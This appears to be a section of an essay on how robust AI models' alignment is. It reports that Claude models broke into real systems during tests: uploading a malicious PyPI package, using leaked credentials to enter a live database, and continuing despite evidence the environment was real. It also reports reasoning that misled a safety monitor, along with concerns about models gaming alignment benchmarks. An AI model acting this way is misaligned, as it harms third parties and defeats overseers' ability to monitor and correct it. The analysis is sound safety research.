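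### Agents that explained the evidence away

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. None of them involved a long conversation or further training. An outside partner had built the tests, gave Claude a fictional company to hack, and told it that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. The models worked alone for 10 to 34 hours per run.

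The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that scan new packages. One firm's system leaked login details, which the model used to get into the firm's live database. Throughout, the model mostly described the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning.

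To test whether Mythos 5 could recognize that the system was real, Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run separately. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly reached that conclusion after only about 1 in 100 of its actions. It had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it, as in Millière's examples of implausible stories.

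Changing the model's stated beliefs did not change its actions either. Anthropic reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the PyPI plan, adding evidence that the internet was real. The share of replies that mentioned this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still went beyond its test environment about 45% of the time, the same as before. It stopped uploading the package as planned only when told explicitly that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of reruns.

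A reminder of the rules became less effective as the model took more actions after it. The model stopped 90% of the time when a user message saying that only the named systems were in scope came immediately before its next action, 55% of the time with one action in between, and 40% with three. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Lu and colleagues' models also responded strongly to the latest message. This may be one reason a persona is hard to maintain during long agentic work, where no user writes anything after the first prompt that might bring the model back to it.

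Anthropic calls the faults biased reasoning and recklessness, which don't look much like the malice of emergent misalignment. None of the models pursued goals beyond the task or tried to hide what it had done. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission, because the company shared a name with the fictional one. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that its surroundings were real, but it carried on in most reruns from the same part of the transcript.

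So a model can keep much of a decent character and still do harm if its reasoning about the facts is biased towards conclusions that let it finish the task. Someone who would never rob a bank might take the money if they had convinced themselves they were on a film set. Training on what the Assistant values doesn't necessarily fix this, because the model may apply its values correctly to a false picture of the situation. The model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's new monitors missed the problem in the Mythos 5 transcript because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

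The checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack and further safeguards apply. That is probably right, but the rarity of such pressure doesn't show how well the persona withstands it.

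### Low risk, but for what reason?

A model may be correctly judged safe for reasons that have little to do with its character. In an August 2026 report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this rating for the evaluation group METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the rating was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training.

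They called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They didn't measure how stable Claude's persona is, so their review doesn't show that alignment training failed. It does mean that a record without catastrophes is weak evidence for a robust persona, since a model that couldn't cause a catastrophe would have the same record whatever its character. Models are also becoming more capable, so this reason for low risk won't last.

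### The case for steady progress

Some results look better than this. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation and ran newer models through it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The two newer models also had the lowest rates of biased reasoning on a test Anthropic had kept out of training. Adding more alignment tasks to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on the same test, which makes it more likely that training caused at least part of the improvement.

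OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* offers some evidence that such gains carry over to real use. In its comparison of tests and production, models that scored better on a test also tended to behave better with real users. Models that often reasoned about what a test was for respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, though one would fear the reverse. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, written first for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but is very worried about future ones.

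These results are hard to reconcile with the view that each round of training only blocks the last failure noticed. But they mostly show that newer models are better than older ones. A test can rank models correctly and still give a badly wrong estimate of how often any of them will misbehave under pressure. A rate of 30% is also high, although the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly in this case, that they were in a simulation. Anthropic is cautious about what the figure implies for the real world.

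It is also unclear what the scores measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, finds it hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the companies' alignment benchmarks. Christiano (2026), who helped invent RLHF, argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and that nobody can yet rely on any of the proposed fixes. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of knowing it was being tested. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects tests to become more misleading, and so takes equal scores as a sign that alignment has worsened. OpenAI's own comparison is some reason to doubt this, since awareness of a test didn't make those models look better than they were. But that comparison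 covered respect for warnings, so it provides little evidence about rarer and more serious behaviour.

Much of the disagreement is about how much rare failures matter. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS (2026) is about 90% confident that, on the vast majority of inputs, current AIs reasonably balance what their developers and users intend, but suspects that misbehaviour on the few remaining inputs could be enough for a disaster. Owen Cotton-Barratt replies that most of the risk comes from AIs that consistently have large unintended goals, though he thinks rare lapses make such an outcome considerably more likely.

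An agent that rarely lapses on any one action can still be likely to lapse during a long task. The Mythos 5 run contained 1,881 actions. If an agent had an independent 0.1% chance of doing something seriously wrong at each action, it would do so at least once in 85% of runs that long. To reduce that to 1% of runs, the chance per action would have to be about one in 187,000. The reminder experiment suggests that lapses aren't independent, because a model that has started behaving badly tends to continue. At the same average rate, fewer runs would then contain harmful actions, but those runs would contain more of them.
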